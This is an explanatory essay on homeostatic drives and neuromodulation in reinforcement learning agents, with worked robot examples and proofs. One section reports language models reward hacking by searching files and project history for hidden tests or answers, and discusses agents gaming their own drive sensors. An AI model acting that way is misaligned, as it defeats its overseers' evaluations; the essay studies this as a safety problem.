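# Homeostatic drives and neuromodulation in reinforcement learning agents, and what they mean for AI safety

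## Background: reward, drives and the worry about maximisers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour produces the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code calculates after each step, usually from something in the outside world, such as points in a game or software tests passed. A smaller line of research bases the reward on the agent's internal state. These agents have internal variables, such as a simulated blood sugar level or the charge of a real battery, and receive reward for bringing them back towards target values, much as an animal eats when its blood sugar falls. Related research imitates brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which change how readily neurons respond and learn, by using similar signals to adjust an agent's learning as it runs.

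Much of this work set out to explain animals or to build robots that can look after themselves. It is also of interest for AI safety, because a system with a stopping point, such as a thermostat that stops heating once the room is warm, sounds less dangerous than one without.

### A robot that must recharge

Suppose a robot sweeps the floors of an office building and has to return to a dock to recharge. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. At each step the robot is in some *state* (where it is, how much charge it has left, which rooms are still dirty) and the agent picks an *action* (sweep, move, dock or wait). The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its *policy*. The designers set a *reward* of 1 for every step spent sweeping dirty floor, 0 for anything else, and −10 if the battery dies and somebody has to carry the robot back.

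The agent does not learn to maximise the next reward alone. It learns to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10, and a flat battery ten steps away counts for about −3.5 now. At γ = 0.5, the same flat battery counts for about −0.01, and by the time it counts enough to change the robot's route, the dock may be out of reach.

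The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The robot starts with no idea of these values and learns them by correcting its own guesses. Say it is in a state whose value it puts at 6. It sweeps for one step, collects a reward of 1, and lands in a state it values at 5. Its new evidence is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, half a point less than it expected. That shortfall is the *prediction error*:

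δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the old state and V(s′) the value of the new one. The agent then moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the evidence. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 6 becomes 5.95. Over many thousands of steps these small corrections carry the cost of a flat battery backwards, to earlier states from which the robot could still have reached the dock, and it learns to leave a dirty room while it has charge in hand.

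In this design, the charge matters only because a flat battery interrupts the sweeping and incurs a 10-point penalty. A designer could instead set a target charge, such as 70 per cent, and reward the robot for moving towards it. Lithium cells age faster if they sit full or run flat, so a target between the two makes sense. The terms for describing this second design come from physiology.

### Homeostasis, setpoints and anticipation

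*Homeostasis* means keeping an internal variable near a target value when both too little and too much are bad. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926 and described the idea at length in 1929. He built on Claude Bernard, who had written half a century earlier that a free and independent life requires a constant internal environment.

*Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) shows that Cannon's idea of homeostasis was looser than the version in most textbooks. He chose the prefix *homeo-*, "similar", over *homo-*, "same", because he expected conditions inside the body to vary. In his worked example, blood sugar, he considered variation between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre ordinary. Above that range the body stores sugar in the liver and muscles, and below it the body releases some of that sugar. Serious symptoms start only at around 45, and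 sugar overflows into the kidneys only above 180.

The *setpoint*, a single target value, came from the cyberneticists, the mathematicians and engineers who in the 1940s turned feedback control into a general theory of purposeful behaviour. Their model was the thermostat, which measures a variable, compares it with the target and acts on the difference. Some physiologists doubt that bodies contain any such reference value, and one of them, Romanovsky, prefers the term "balance point" for the level at which many separate control loops happen to settle. The doubt matters less to an engineer, who can write a setpoint into the code. But the choice between a range and a point still matters, because an agent with a range need do nothing while the variable stays inside it, whereas a point leaves almost no such slack.

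A *drive* is a number that is zero when the internal state is at its setpoint and grows as the state moves away from it. *Interoception* is an agent's sensing of its own internal state. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how, in animals, part of the hypothalamus responds to hormones whose levels reflect hunger and the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate. The sweeping robot senses its charge through a battery gauge. A gauge can be wrong, and an agent may find a way to change the reading without charging the battery. Later sections treat this as one form of drive hacking.

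W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, extended the idea of homeostasis from the inside of the body to behaviour. In 1948 he finished the homeostat, a machine made from four linked Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had a magnet on top, and if somebody disturbed the machine, it adapted until the magnets settled near the centre again. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps an animal's "essential variables" within physiological limits. For example, a kitten may stalk, sniff at or walk into the first fire it meets, while an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold and moves as the fire burns up or dies down. Ashby thought the same principle covered sweating, an antelope's long search for a way down to the river, and the roof and springs of a car.

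He pointed out that holding some variables constant may require vigorous activity in others. A good thermostat, for example, reacts strongly to a small change in temperature. A system with a modest target may therefore still act vigorously to maintain it.

Bodies also regulate themselves by anticipation, acting or shifting a setpoint before a need arises. This is called *allostasis*, a term Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988 and described as "stability through change". They meant it to replace homeostasis, but Bechtel and Bich think this is unnecessary because Cannon's original concept already allows for anticipation.

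Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals learned to anticipate a drop in body temperature. Each day, the experimenters gave the animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A robot that tops up its battery before a long shift is doing something similar.

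### Hull's drive-reduction theory and its decline

Rewarding an agent for reducing a drive is an old idea. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull based a general theory of learning on it in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), and his theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. Hull held that an animal learns to repeat whatever it was doing when a drive fell. For example, when a hungry rat presses a bar and gets food, its hunger drops, and the link between seeing the bar and pressing it grows stronger.

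*Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (Hull, 1949) treats the strength of a learned response as a product of several factors, including drive, habit, the size of the incentive and the delay before it arrives. Because the factors are multiplied, a perfectly trained rat with no drive would not respond. The paper also ties reinforcement to a fall in the nerve signals that mark a need, whereas Hull had wavered between the need and its signal in his 1943 book. The two usually fall together, but much of the later trouble with the theory came from cases in which they do not.

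Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, gives most weight to 1960s experiments with brain electrodes. Rats worked eagerly to switch on a current, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, and the same current made them eat, drink or mate. If reward were the reduction of a drive, the rats should have avoided a current that increased their drives.

The feeding studies were nearly as hard to reconcile with Hull's theory. In some, rats failed to press a bar for food delivered straight into the stomach, but learned to do so when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, and that relief from hunger is a surprisingly weak reward by itself. The question is not quite settled. In one recent study,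 mice avoided a flavour they had tasted while experimenters stimulated their hunger neurons, as Hull would have expected, but in another, mice worked to turn those neurons on.

Keramati and Gutkin revive Hull's theory, but argue that the original could not explain why animals act before they have any deficit, why money or a light that predicts food becomes rewarding, or why food delivered through a vein is not rewarding. The second criticism is a little unfair to Hull, whose 1949 list includes a corollary on such secondary reinforcement. Reinforcement learning adds a working rule for it, the prediction error, which passes value back from the food to whatever reliably comes before it. The same rule explains why animals act before they have a deficit. For food delivered through a vein, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a mouthful will do for the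 body, and computes reward from that estimate. Food that bypasses the mouth then produces no reward, and saccharin, which has no calories, produces more than its effect on the body justifies.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, in which reward is the reduction of a drive, grew out of this repair. The failures of Hull's theory as psychology do not count directly against this approach as engineering, since a designer can define reward as drive reduction whether or not rats work that way. But the saccharin problem applies to any agent that computes its reward from an estimate of its needs, because anything that falsely lowers the estimate will also be rewarding.

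### Why safety researchers fear maximisers

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same weakness in a more general form. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they reward a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to go along with it. For example, they might reward a cleaning robot for the dust in its bag because that is easier to measure than how clean the floor is. This proxy works well enough while the robot can collect dust only by sweeping the floor. A more capable robot may learn to empty its bag onto the floor and sweep up the same dust again. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimise for the measure itself.

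*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. It remains common in the most capable language models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave such models hard programming problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the file system for hidden tests, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak.

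There is some evidence that reinforcement learning itself leads models to exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two older DeepSeek models. V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 per cent, and R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, at 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers one model family on one benchmark, so it is only suggestive. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this happens because, when the reward depends only on a matching final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and the objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it searched for.

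The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme example of this worry. A machine far more capable than people, with the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including human beings. It does this because more paperclips always serve its goal better and the world is full of usable material, not out of malice.

That story depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly an agent is pushed towards ever more extreme ways of raising its score. The obvious remedy is a *bounded objective*, one whose best attainable value is finite, so that the agent can have enough. For example, a robot whose charge is at its setpoint gains nothing from more electricity.

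The coding models are a reason to be cautious about that remedy, because they hacked a reward that was already bounded. Once every test passed, they could not score any higher. A bound removes the incentive to keep seeking more reward forever, but an agent still has a reason to reach the maximum by a shortcut.

### What counts as reward, and how the agent learns

Drives and neuromodulators have different roles in the formulas above, though discussions of brain-inspired agents often confuse them. Drives determine what counts as reward, so they set r. *Neuromodulators*, brain chemicals that change how large groups of neurons respond or learn, control how the agent learns and chooses. In an artificial agent, the equivalent signals adjust quantities such as the learning rate, the discount factor γ, or the randomness of its choices. The sweeping robot could have either feature without the other.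 A battery drive would change its aims. A signal that raised its learning rate whenever its predictions started to fail, perhaps because somebody had moved the furniture, would change how fast it adapted but not its aims.

Drives and neuromodulation are linked in brains. Keramati and Gutkin point out that ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them, so the state of the body directly affects learning. The distinction is still useful for safety, because the benefit hoped for from bounded objectives depends on drives. Better control of learning through neuromodulation does not help if the reward is wrong, since the agent will only learn the wrong thing sooner.

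An agent with drives can stop when a drive is satisfied, and it is penalised for both too much and too little. But it might learn to manipulate its internal reading without correcting the underlying state, and it may vigorously defend that state against disturbance, as Ashby's thermostat does with temperature. The question is whether bounded drives weaken optimisation pressure or mainly add new ways to fail.

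## How reward is computed from a drive

How strongly a drive influences an agent depends on the total reward it produces over time, which can be calculated exactly. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising its reward for drive reduction also keeps its internal state as close to the setpoint as it can. Their proof depends on conditions that a designer could easily break without noticing.

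### From internal state to reward

The internal state H is a list of numbers, one for each variable the agent regulates, such as glucose, temperature or the saltiness of the blood. The setpoint H* is the list of their target values. The drive combines all the deviations into one number:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

That is, take the distance of each variable from its target, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The exponents m and n are free parameters, and much of the agent's behaviour turns out to depend on them. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field. (The 2014 paper has both at 1 here, which is a slip.)

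An event such as a meal changes the internal state by some amount K. The reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The sweeping robot has a target charge of 70 per cent. If h is its deviation from that target in units of ten percentage points, its drive can be defined as D = h², which is what n = 4 and m = 2 give for a single variable. At 40 per cent the robot is 3 units short and its drive is 9, so charging to 70 per cent gives a reward of 9. Draining from 40 to 20 per cent instead raises the drive to 25, which gives a reward of −16. Charging from 70 to 80 per cent gives a reward of −1, because the drive rises by the same amount whether the charge is above or below the target.

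The same electricity can earn the agent a reward or a penalty depending on its internal variables, so its state has to include those variables as well as its surroundings. The agent otherwise learns as before, computing a prediction error from the reward r and using it to correct its value estimates.

### Why these rewards add up to stability

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted return is then

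G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. D₁ appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)S, where S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …

S is the discounted sum of the drives the agent passes through. The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ < 1, so the agent can raise the return only by lowering S. A policy therefore maximises reward if and only if it minimises discounted deviation.

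Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. If a path stops somewhere else after T steps, the last drive has no partner to cancel against, and the identity becomes

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)S − γᵀD(end)

The extra term equals what the agent would have lost by staying at its final deviation forever. It can make the two aims conflict when training runs in short episodes. Suppose an episode lasts two steps and γ is 0.9. A robot whose deviation goes 3, 0, 1 collects a return of 8.1, while one whose deviation goes 3, 2, 0 collects 8.6. The second robot gets the higher return even though its discounted sum of drives is 4, compared with 0.9 for the first. An agent can therefore earn more by ending an episode at the setpoint than by spending most of the episode there.

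For an agent that runs indefinitely and whose internal variables stay within limits, the extra term shrinks to zero. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) prove the matching result for continuous time, where the value of a state equals its drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted integral of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, maximising value again means minimising deviation, even if the path does not end at the setpoint.

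The identity also means that the return G can never exceed D₀, because a drive is never negative. In this precise sense, a drive is a bounded objective. A robot at 40 per cent charge can get a return of at most 9, however long it runs, and a robot already at its setpoint can get at most 0. A robot also can't gain by running its battery down and recharging it, because the penalty for the fall comes first and outweighs the discounted reward for the recovery.

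In the 2014 model, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so, as Laurencon and colleagues point out, the agent only has to reach the setpoint once and can then rest there for good. A real battery runs down, but the ceiling on total reward still holds as long as the reward counts every change in the drive, including changes the agent did not cause. If the designer counts only the effects of the agent's own actions, the agent is rewarded for each refill but not penalized for each loss. A robot that starts at the setpoint, then loses and regains one unit of charge every step, would earn 1 per step, or a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9.

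*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulates salt-hungry rats and calculates the reward on each trial before subtracting the sodium the body has lost, so the reward doesn't count that loss. This mistake is easy to make, but it is harmless here because the simulated rats learn the immediate reward of each drink and don't plan ahead. An agent that did plan ahead would have a reason to prefer losing sodium, because it could then earn reward by replacing it.

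### Why the agent has to discount

The robot can get from 40 to 70 per cent charge in two steps in either of two ways. It can charge to 70 per cent in the first step and stay there, so its deviation goes 3, 0, 0. Or it can drain to 20 per cent in the first step and charge to 70 per cent in the second, so its deviation goes 3, 5, 0.

| Path of h | Drives | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 1 |
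|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 0 | 9, 25, 0 | −16, 25 | 6.5 | 9 |

With γ at 0.9, the detour lowers the return by 2.5, which matches the (1 − 0.9) × 25 given by the identity. Without discounting, the detour doesn't change the return. A later fall in the drive cancels each rise, and the return depends only on where the path starts and ends, so a path that nearly drained the battery would earn the same return as the direct one.

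Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to stay stable, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount. They compare the problem to an hour's walk in the hills from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, in which the walker tries to keep the sum of the heights along the way low. A walker who gives more weight to heights early in the walk goes down quickly and stays at the bottom as long as possible. If all heights have equal weight, they write, the sum depends only on the two end points.

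That last step is wrong as stated, because stability does not itself require discounting. The sum of the *changes* in height depends only on the end points, but the sum of the heights depends on the route. If an undiscounted robot received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, its total penalty would be 0 on one path and 25 on the other. Discounting becomes necessary because Keramati and Gutkin chose to reward changes in the drive instead of penalising its level.

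In the published reviews of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, one reviewer raised a different objection, that the argument assumes an animal can take any path, such as warming to 45°C and then cooling to 37°C. An animal would die at 45°C, so discounting is hardly needed to explain why it avoids that path. The reviewer thought an unpredictable future was a much more plausible reason to discount. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation for discounting.

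They also simulated how an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. The agent starts 30 units from the setpoint with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down on each trial. It moves at random at first, but each step away from the setpoint brings an immediate punishment, which makes the same step less likely next time. In a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents run for 1,500 trials each, the furthest any went was 61 units.

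This is reassuring only where danger grows gradually, so that each bad step is a warning of the next. It does not protect against a single action that puts the agent in a state it cannot recover from. The agents also stayed within bounds with the discount factor γ set to 0 and to 1, so their safety did not depend on discounting.

The size of γ matters even below 1. At 0.99, the robot's detour through 20 per cent charge reduces its discounted return by 0.25 instead of 2.5. The direct path is still the best one, but the difference is so slight that a small error in the robot's learned values, or a small reward from another source, can make it take the detour.

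### Drive reduction as reward shaping

Machine learning researchers had already encountered this kind of cancellation while working on another problem. Rewards for success are often rare, so designers add bonuses along the way to guide the agent, a practice called *reward shaping*. But in an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

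Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid the problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pay a bonus for each move from s to s′ of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Bonuses of this form cancel along any path, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles, and the best policy does not change. The three authors also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

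Now set the potential to minus the drive, so that states near the setpoint rank highest. The bonus becomes D(before) − γD(after), and the reward for drive reduction splits into two parts:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is a shaping reward. On the robot's detour it is −13.5 on the first step and 25 on the second, for a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9, the same as on the direct path. The other part is a small penalty for every step the agent spends away from its setpoint. This penalty is 2.5 on the first step of the detour and zero everywhere else, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two paths. When γ = 1, the penalty disappears, leaving only the shaping reward with no separate goal, so every route back to the setpoint earns the same total.

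An agent rewarded for reducing its drive therefore has the same best policy as one that receives only the penalty for its remaining drive, because the shaping part affects only how fast the agent learns. When the agent keeps its values in a table, shaping is equivalent to using the shaping potential Φ as the first guess at every value, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the agent starts by guessing that a state is worse the further it lies from the setpoint. This kind of starting guess may explain why rewards based on the difference in drive worked best when *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in agents built on neural networks.

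Because of the split, a drive added to some other reward can be too weak to change what the agent does. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it sweeps, and γ is 0.99. If it sweeps without a break, its motor settles three units above the target temperature. If it rests every fifth step, the motor stays on target. Cooling down by three units gives an immediate reward of 9, but running hot is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.09 per step. Resting loses an average of 0.2 per step in sweeping reward, so the best policy is never to rest. If the designer had penalised the drive itself, the penalty for running hot would be 9 per step and the robot would rest.

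### What a curved drive predicts

The proof works for any drive that is zero at the setpoint and positive elsewhere. The shape of the drive affects how an agent behaves on its way to the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, so that along any one variable the drive rises more and more steeply with distance from the setpoint. They show that this reproduces four well-known features of animal behaviour, as long as the animal is still below its setpoint.

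Charging by a larger amount brings more reward until the battery reaches its target, but each further unit adds less. Starting from 40 per cent charge, the robot gets a reward of 5 for one unit, 8 for two and 9 for three. A fourth unit takes the battery past its target, and the total falls to 8. If the robot charges to 100 per cent, the total is zero.

The same amount of a resource brings more reward when the agent needs it more. One unit of charge brings a reward of 9 when a robot's battery is at 20 per cent, 5 at 40 per cent and 1 at 60 per cent. Experimenters measure something similar in rats by raising the number of lever presses required for each portion of food until the rat gives up. Hungrier rats keep pressing for longer, and so do rats working for bigger portions.

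A large deviation in one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the robot's motor is also four units too hot, the reward for the charge at 40 per cent falls from 5 to about 1.9, because the m-th root flattens the drive as the total deviation grows. Needs also interact in animals, where hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Laurencon and colleagues show, for the straight-line drive, that a second need shrinks penalties as well as rewards. With the robot's drive, overcharging by one unit from the setpoint normally brings a penalty of 1, but only 0.03 when the motor is overheated. An agent with one severe need therefore has very little reason to avoid harm in another area. With m = 1, the drives would add up and the needs would not interact, so the choice of m also matters when a designer has to balance several drives.

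The agent also avoids risk. At 40 per cent charge, one unit for certain is worth 5, while an even chance of nothing or two units is worth 4 on average. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent could stay in either of two compartments that supplied the same average amount of energy, one steadily and one erratically. That average matched what the agent used, so its energy level stayed around the setpoint. The agent learned to prefer the steady compartment.

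This behaviour only partly fits prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, although Yoshida and colleagues call it compatible in their review. At 40 per cent, losing a unit gives the robot a reward of −7 and gaining one gives +5, so a loss outweighs an equal gain, as the theory predicts. But people will often gamble to escape a certain loss, and this robot would not, because losing one unit for certain gives −7, while an even chance of losing nothing or two units gives −8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin list the difference in people's attitudes to risky gains and risky losses among the things their drive does not yet explain.

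These features follow more from the exponents than from homeostasis itself. With a plain distance, D = |h|, the proof still holds, but one unit of charge is worth the same at 20 per cent as at 60, and the robot is indifferent to a gamble unless it might overshoot. A reviewer complained that the numerical results seemed to come from tuning free parameters. The complaint is partly fair for the shape of the drive, since the exponents are included to fit the behaviour.

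A simpler family of models learns a fixed value for each kind of reward and multiplies it by the current need. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes one such scheme, in which the agent learns separate values for food, water and salt and weights each by how far the body is from its setpoint. The weight for salt turns negative when the body has too much. A change in need therefore alters the agent's preferences immediately, without relearning. Keramati and Gutkin show that multiplying need by amount is the first-order approximation to their own reward, so the two methods give similar rewards for small portions but different ones for large portions. For a robot at 40 per cent charge, the approximation gives a reward of 6 per unit of charge however much it takes, while the reward from drive reduction peaks at three units and then declines. An experiment that gives large portions to slightly hungry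 animals could distinguish between the two models.

### Acting before the need arises

An agent whose drive is zero at the setpoint can still learn to act before a disturbance. In the alcohol experiment described earlier, animals learned to warm up before an injection that would cool them. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that receives a cue and can either start warming itself or do nothing. An hour later, its temperature drops. The agent scores each choice by the discounted drive reductions over the following 24 hours, and over repeated trials it learns to choose warming. If the cue then arrives without the alcohol, the agent's temperature overshoots the setpoint, as the animals' did.

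Suppose the alcohol will lower the temperature by 2 units on the second step only, and warming in advance raises it by 1 unit on the first two steps and then wears off. Without warming, the deviations are 0, −2, 0. With warming, they are 1, −1, 0. At γ = 0.9 and D = h², the discounted sums of drives are 3.6 without warming and 1.9 with it, so it is better to accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. If the drive were plain distance, the sums would be 1.8 and 1.9, and warming in advance would be slightly worse. Here too, the result depends partly on the curve of the drive.

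This can happen without any change to the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin read allostasis theory as limiting anticipation to reflexes triggered by a cue. In their model, it can be any action the agent has learned, and they predict that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when it hears a signal for cold. Yoshida and colleagues add the case of internal variables that depend on one another. During an infection, a fever temporarily moves body temperature away from normal but helps to clear the infection, so the total deviation over the illness is smaller. An agent with a modest setpoint may therefore deliberately move far from it if it predicts that this will reduce its total deviation.

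### Drive as surprise

Drive can also be interpreted in terms of probability, which links the theory to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*. According to this principle, organisms act to minimise *surprise*, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state. A human body temperature of 42°C is very improbable, so its surprise is much higher than that of 37°C.

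Keramati and Gutkin suppose that evolution has left each species with a characteristic distribution of internal states, in which the probability of a state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)). The drive D(H) is then the negative logarithm of that probability, plus a constant. The constant cancels when one drive is subtracted from another, so the reward for an event is the logarithm of the ratio of the new state's probability to the old state's. For D = h², the distribution is a bell curve around the setpoint. The setpoint is e⁹, or about 8,100, times more probable than a state 3 units away, so moving from that state to the setpoint gives a reward of 9.

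The match is exact because the spread was chosen to make it so. The drive was not derived from measurements of how often animals occupy different internal states. In practice, free-energy models rely on approximate statistical inference and have no separate reward, whereas a homeostatic agent has to compute a reward and learn from it.

One of the paper's reviewers, who originated the free-energy principle, found it "a little self-evident" that reinforcement learning could be applied to homeostasis. He also thought that arbitrary parameters such as γ, m and n weakened the paper's claim to have found what an animal *ought* to do. Another reviewer noted that the proof holds only because of how the paper defines reward. Both points are fair. The identity follows from the definition, so a designer who adopts the definition also gets the result. Only experiments can settle whether brains compute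 reward in this way.

### Tests on salt, water and dopamine

Salt is a good test because the same taste can be attractive or repellent. Rats normally avoid strong salt water, but they drink it eagerly after a drug depletes their sodium. They drink lithium chloride just as eagerly because it tastes much like table salt, even though it doesn't correct the deficit. They largely ignore potassium chloride. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward, follows the same pattern.

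Duriez and colleagues gave simulated rats a single drive for sodium. As in the 2014 model, the rats estimate a drink's effect from its taste and compute reward from that estimate. Here they also learn the estimate, adjusting it slightly after each drink towards the effect the drink actually had. The team fitted the model to real rats' drinking, then compared its prediction errors with dopamine recordings they had not used in the fitting.

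The simulated prediction errors followed the same pattern as the measured dopamine responses. Over ten infusions of salt water, the errors were smaller in the last five than in the first five, and they were large for sodium and lithium but almost zero for potassium. The test is less demanding than it sounds, though, because the team chose six parameters to match one number, the share of potassium in what the rats drank (about a tenth). They also scaled the model and data to agree at one point in each comparison. With only five or six rats per group, the lack of a significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that they match.

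They predict that in longer experiments, a rat that can drink both sodium and lithium will come to value the salty taste at about half its true worth, because half of what tastes salty does not help, and will drink more in total before it is sated. A rat with only lithium will drink it at first, then stop as its estimate of the taste's value falls towards zero. A false signal of relief therefore misleads the agent only temporarily, provided the agent can still sense the real effect on its body and correct its estimate.

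*Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (Ozawa, Nakagawa and Uchida, 2025) recorded activity in the dopamine pathway of mice and found that it reflected both positive and negative values of water and salt, depending on the animal's bodily state. According to the University of Osaka's *The brain decides what tastes good according to the body status* (2025), a simulation gave a similar pattern of responses. Drive reduction predicts this change of sign on the two sides of a setpoint, but the need-weighting scheme in *Reward Bases* predicts it too, so the result does not favour either account.

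Yoshida and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Grove and others that separated the taste of a drink from its later effect on the body. Mice learned to prefer the drinks that rehydrated them better. This supports the idea that an animal learns the value of a taste from how its body actually responds to the drink.

The 2014 paper makes a prediction that could be used to test whether animals aim for the setpoint or treat it only as a minimum. Suppose that for an hour each lever press delivers 1 gram of food, and then, without warning, only 0.125 grams. An animal that eats whenever it falls below a minimum should switch directly from slow pressing to steady fast pressing. An animal that aims for the setpoint should wait its usual interval, find the portion too small, and press in a rapid burst until it has made up the difference, before settling into a steady rate.

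Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable. This excludes curiosity and, as of 2014, social contact. Yoshida and colleagues cite later evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate social contact much as they regulate food and water intake. They also cite a proposal that people treat financial goals as setpoints. The original model also keeps the setpoint fixed, although a setpoint that rises with experience might explain drug tolerance.

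Keramati and Gutkin state that maximizing reward is equivalent to keeping the internal state stable only if the agent knows that state exactly and judges the effect of each event without bias. In their simulation of food that tasted better than its contents justified, the agent settled above its setpoint and stayed there. For artificial agents, this assumption of accurate knowledge and unbiased judgment is the one most likely to fail, and agents that game their own drives fail in a similar way.

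## Agents that learn to keep themselves in balance

A drive formula determines how rewarding a meal is, but an agent also has to find the food, get to it and stop eating in time. To learn this from a drive, it needs a body whose reserves run down, a way of sensing that body, a policy that can use the readings, and a lot of practice. Researchers have trained neural networks to do this since at least 2017, mostly in small simulated worlds.

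### From sensing to update

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that needs two nutrients, red and blue. It lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, and eats a ball by bringing its torso close to it. Both nutrients have a setpoint of 0. Each level falls by 0.00015 per time step (a twentieth of a second), and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1, which offsets about 33 seconds of decline. The animal dies if either level goes outside the range from −1 to 1. Starting from the setpoints, it starves in about five and a half minutes if it doesn't eat, but eating eleven balls of one colour in quick succession also kills it. A full training episode runs for 50 minutes, and staying near both setpoints for that long takes about 90 balls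 of each colour.

At every step, the animal's neural network receives 69 numbers. Of these, 27 describe the animal's posture and joints, and 40 give the distance to the nearest red and blue balls in different directions. The last two are interoceptive signals that give the current levels of the two nutrients. Without them, the network could not distinguish hunger from fullness. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for agents that can also sense a partner's internal state (discussed in a later section).

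The network's output sets the torque on eight leg joints. Nobody programmed the animal to walk, so it has to discover walking along with everything else. Its reward at each step is

R = 100 × (d before − d after) − C, where d = red² + blue²

Eating a red ball when the red level is half a unit too low gives a reward of 9, and eating one at the setpoint gives −1. The team added C, a small penalty for tilting the torso and using large torques, to make training easier.

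This animal therefore learns to limit its effort as well as maintain homeostasis, but the penalty for effort is small. Assuming a discount factor of 0.99, the identity in the previous section makes a half-unit deficit equivalent to a penalty of 0.25 per step. The penalty for a torque of 1 on all eight joints is 0.004. Without the factor of 100, the deficit would be equivalent to a penalty of only 0.0025 per step, and the penalty for walking could outweigh it.

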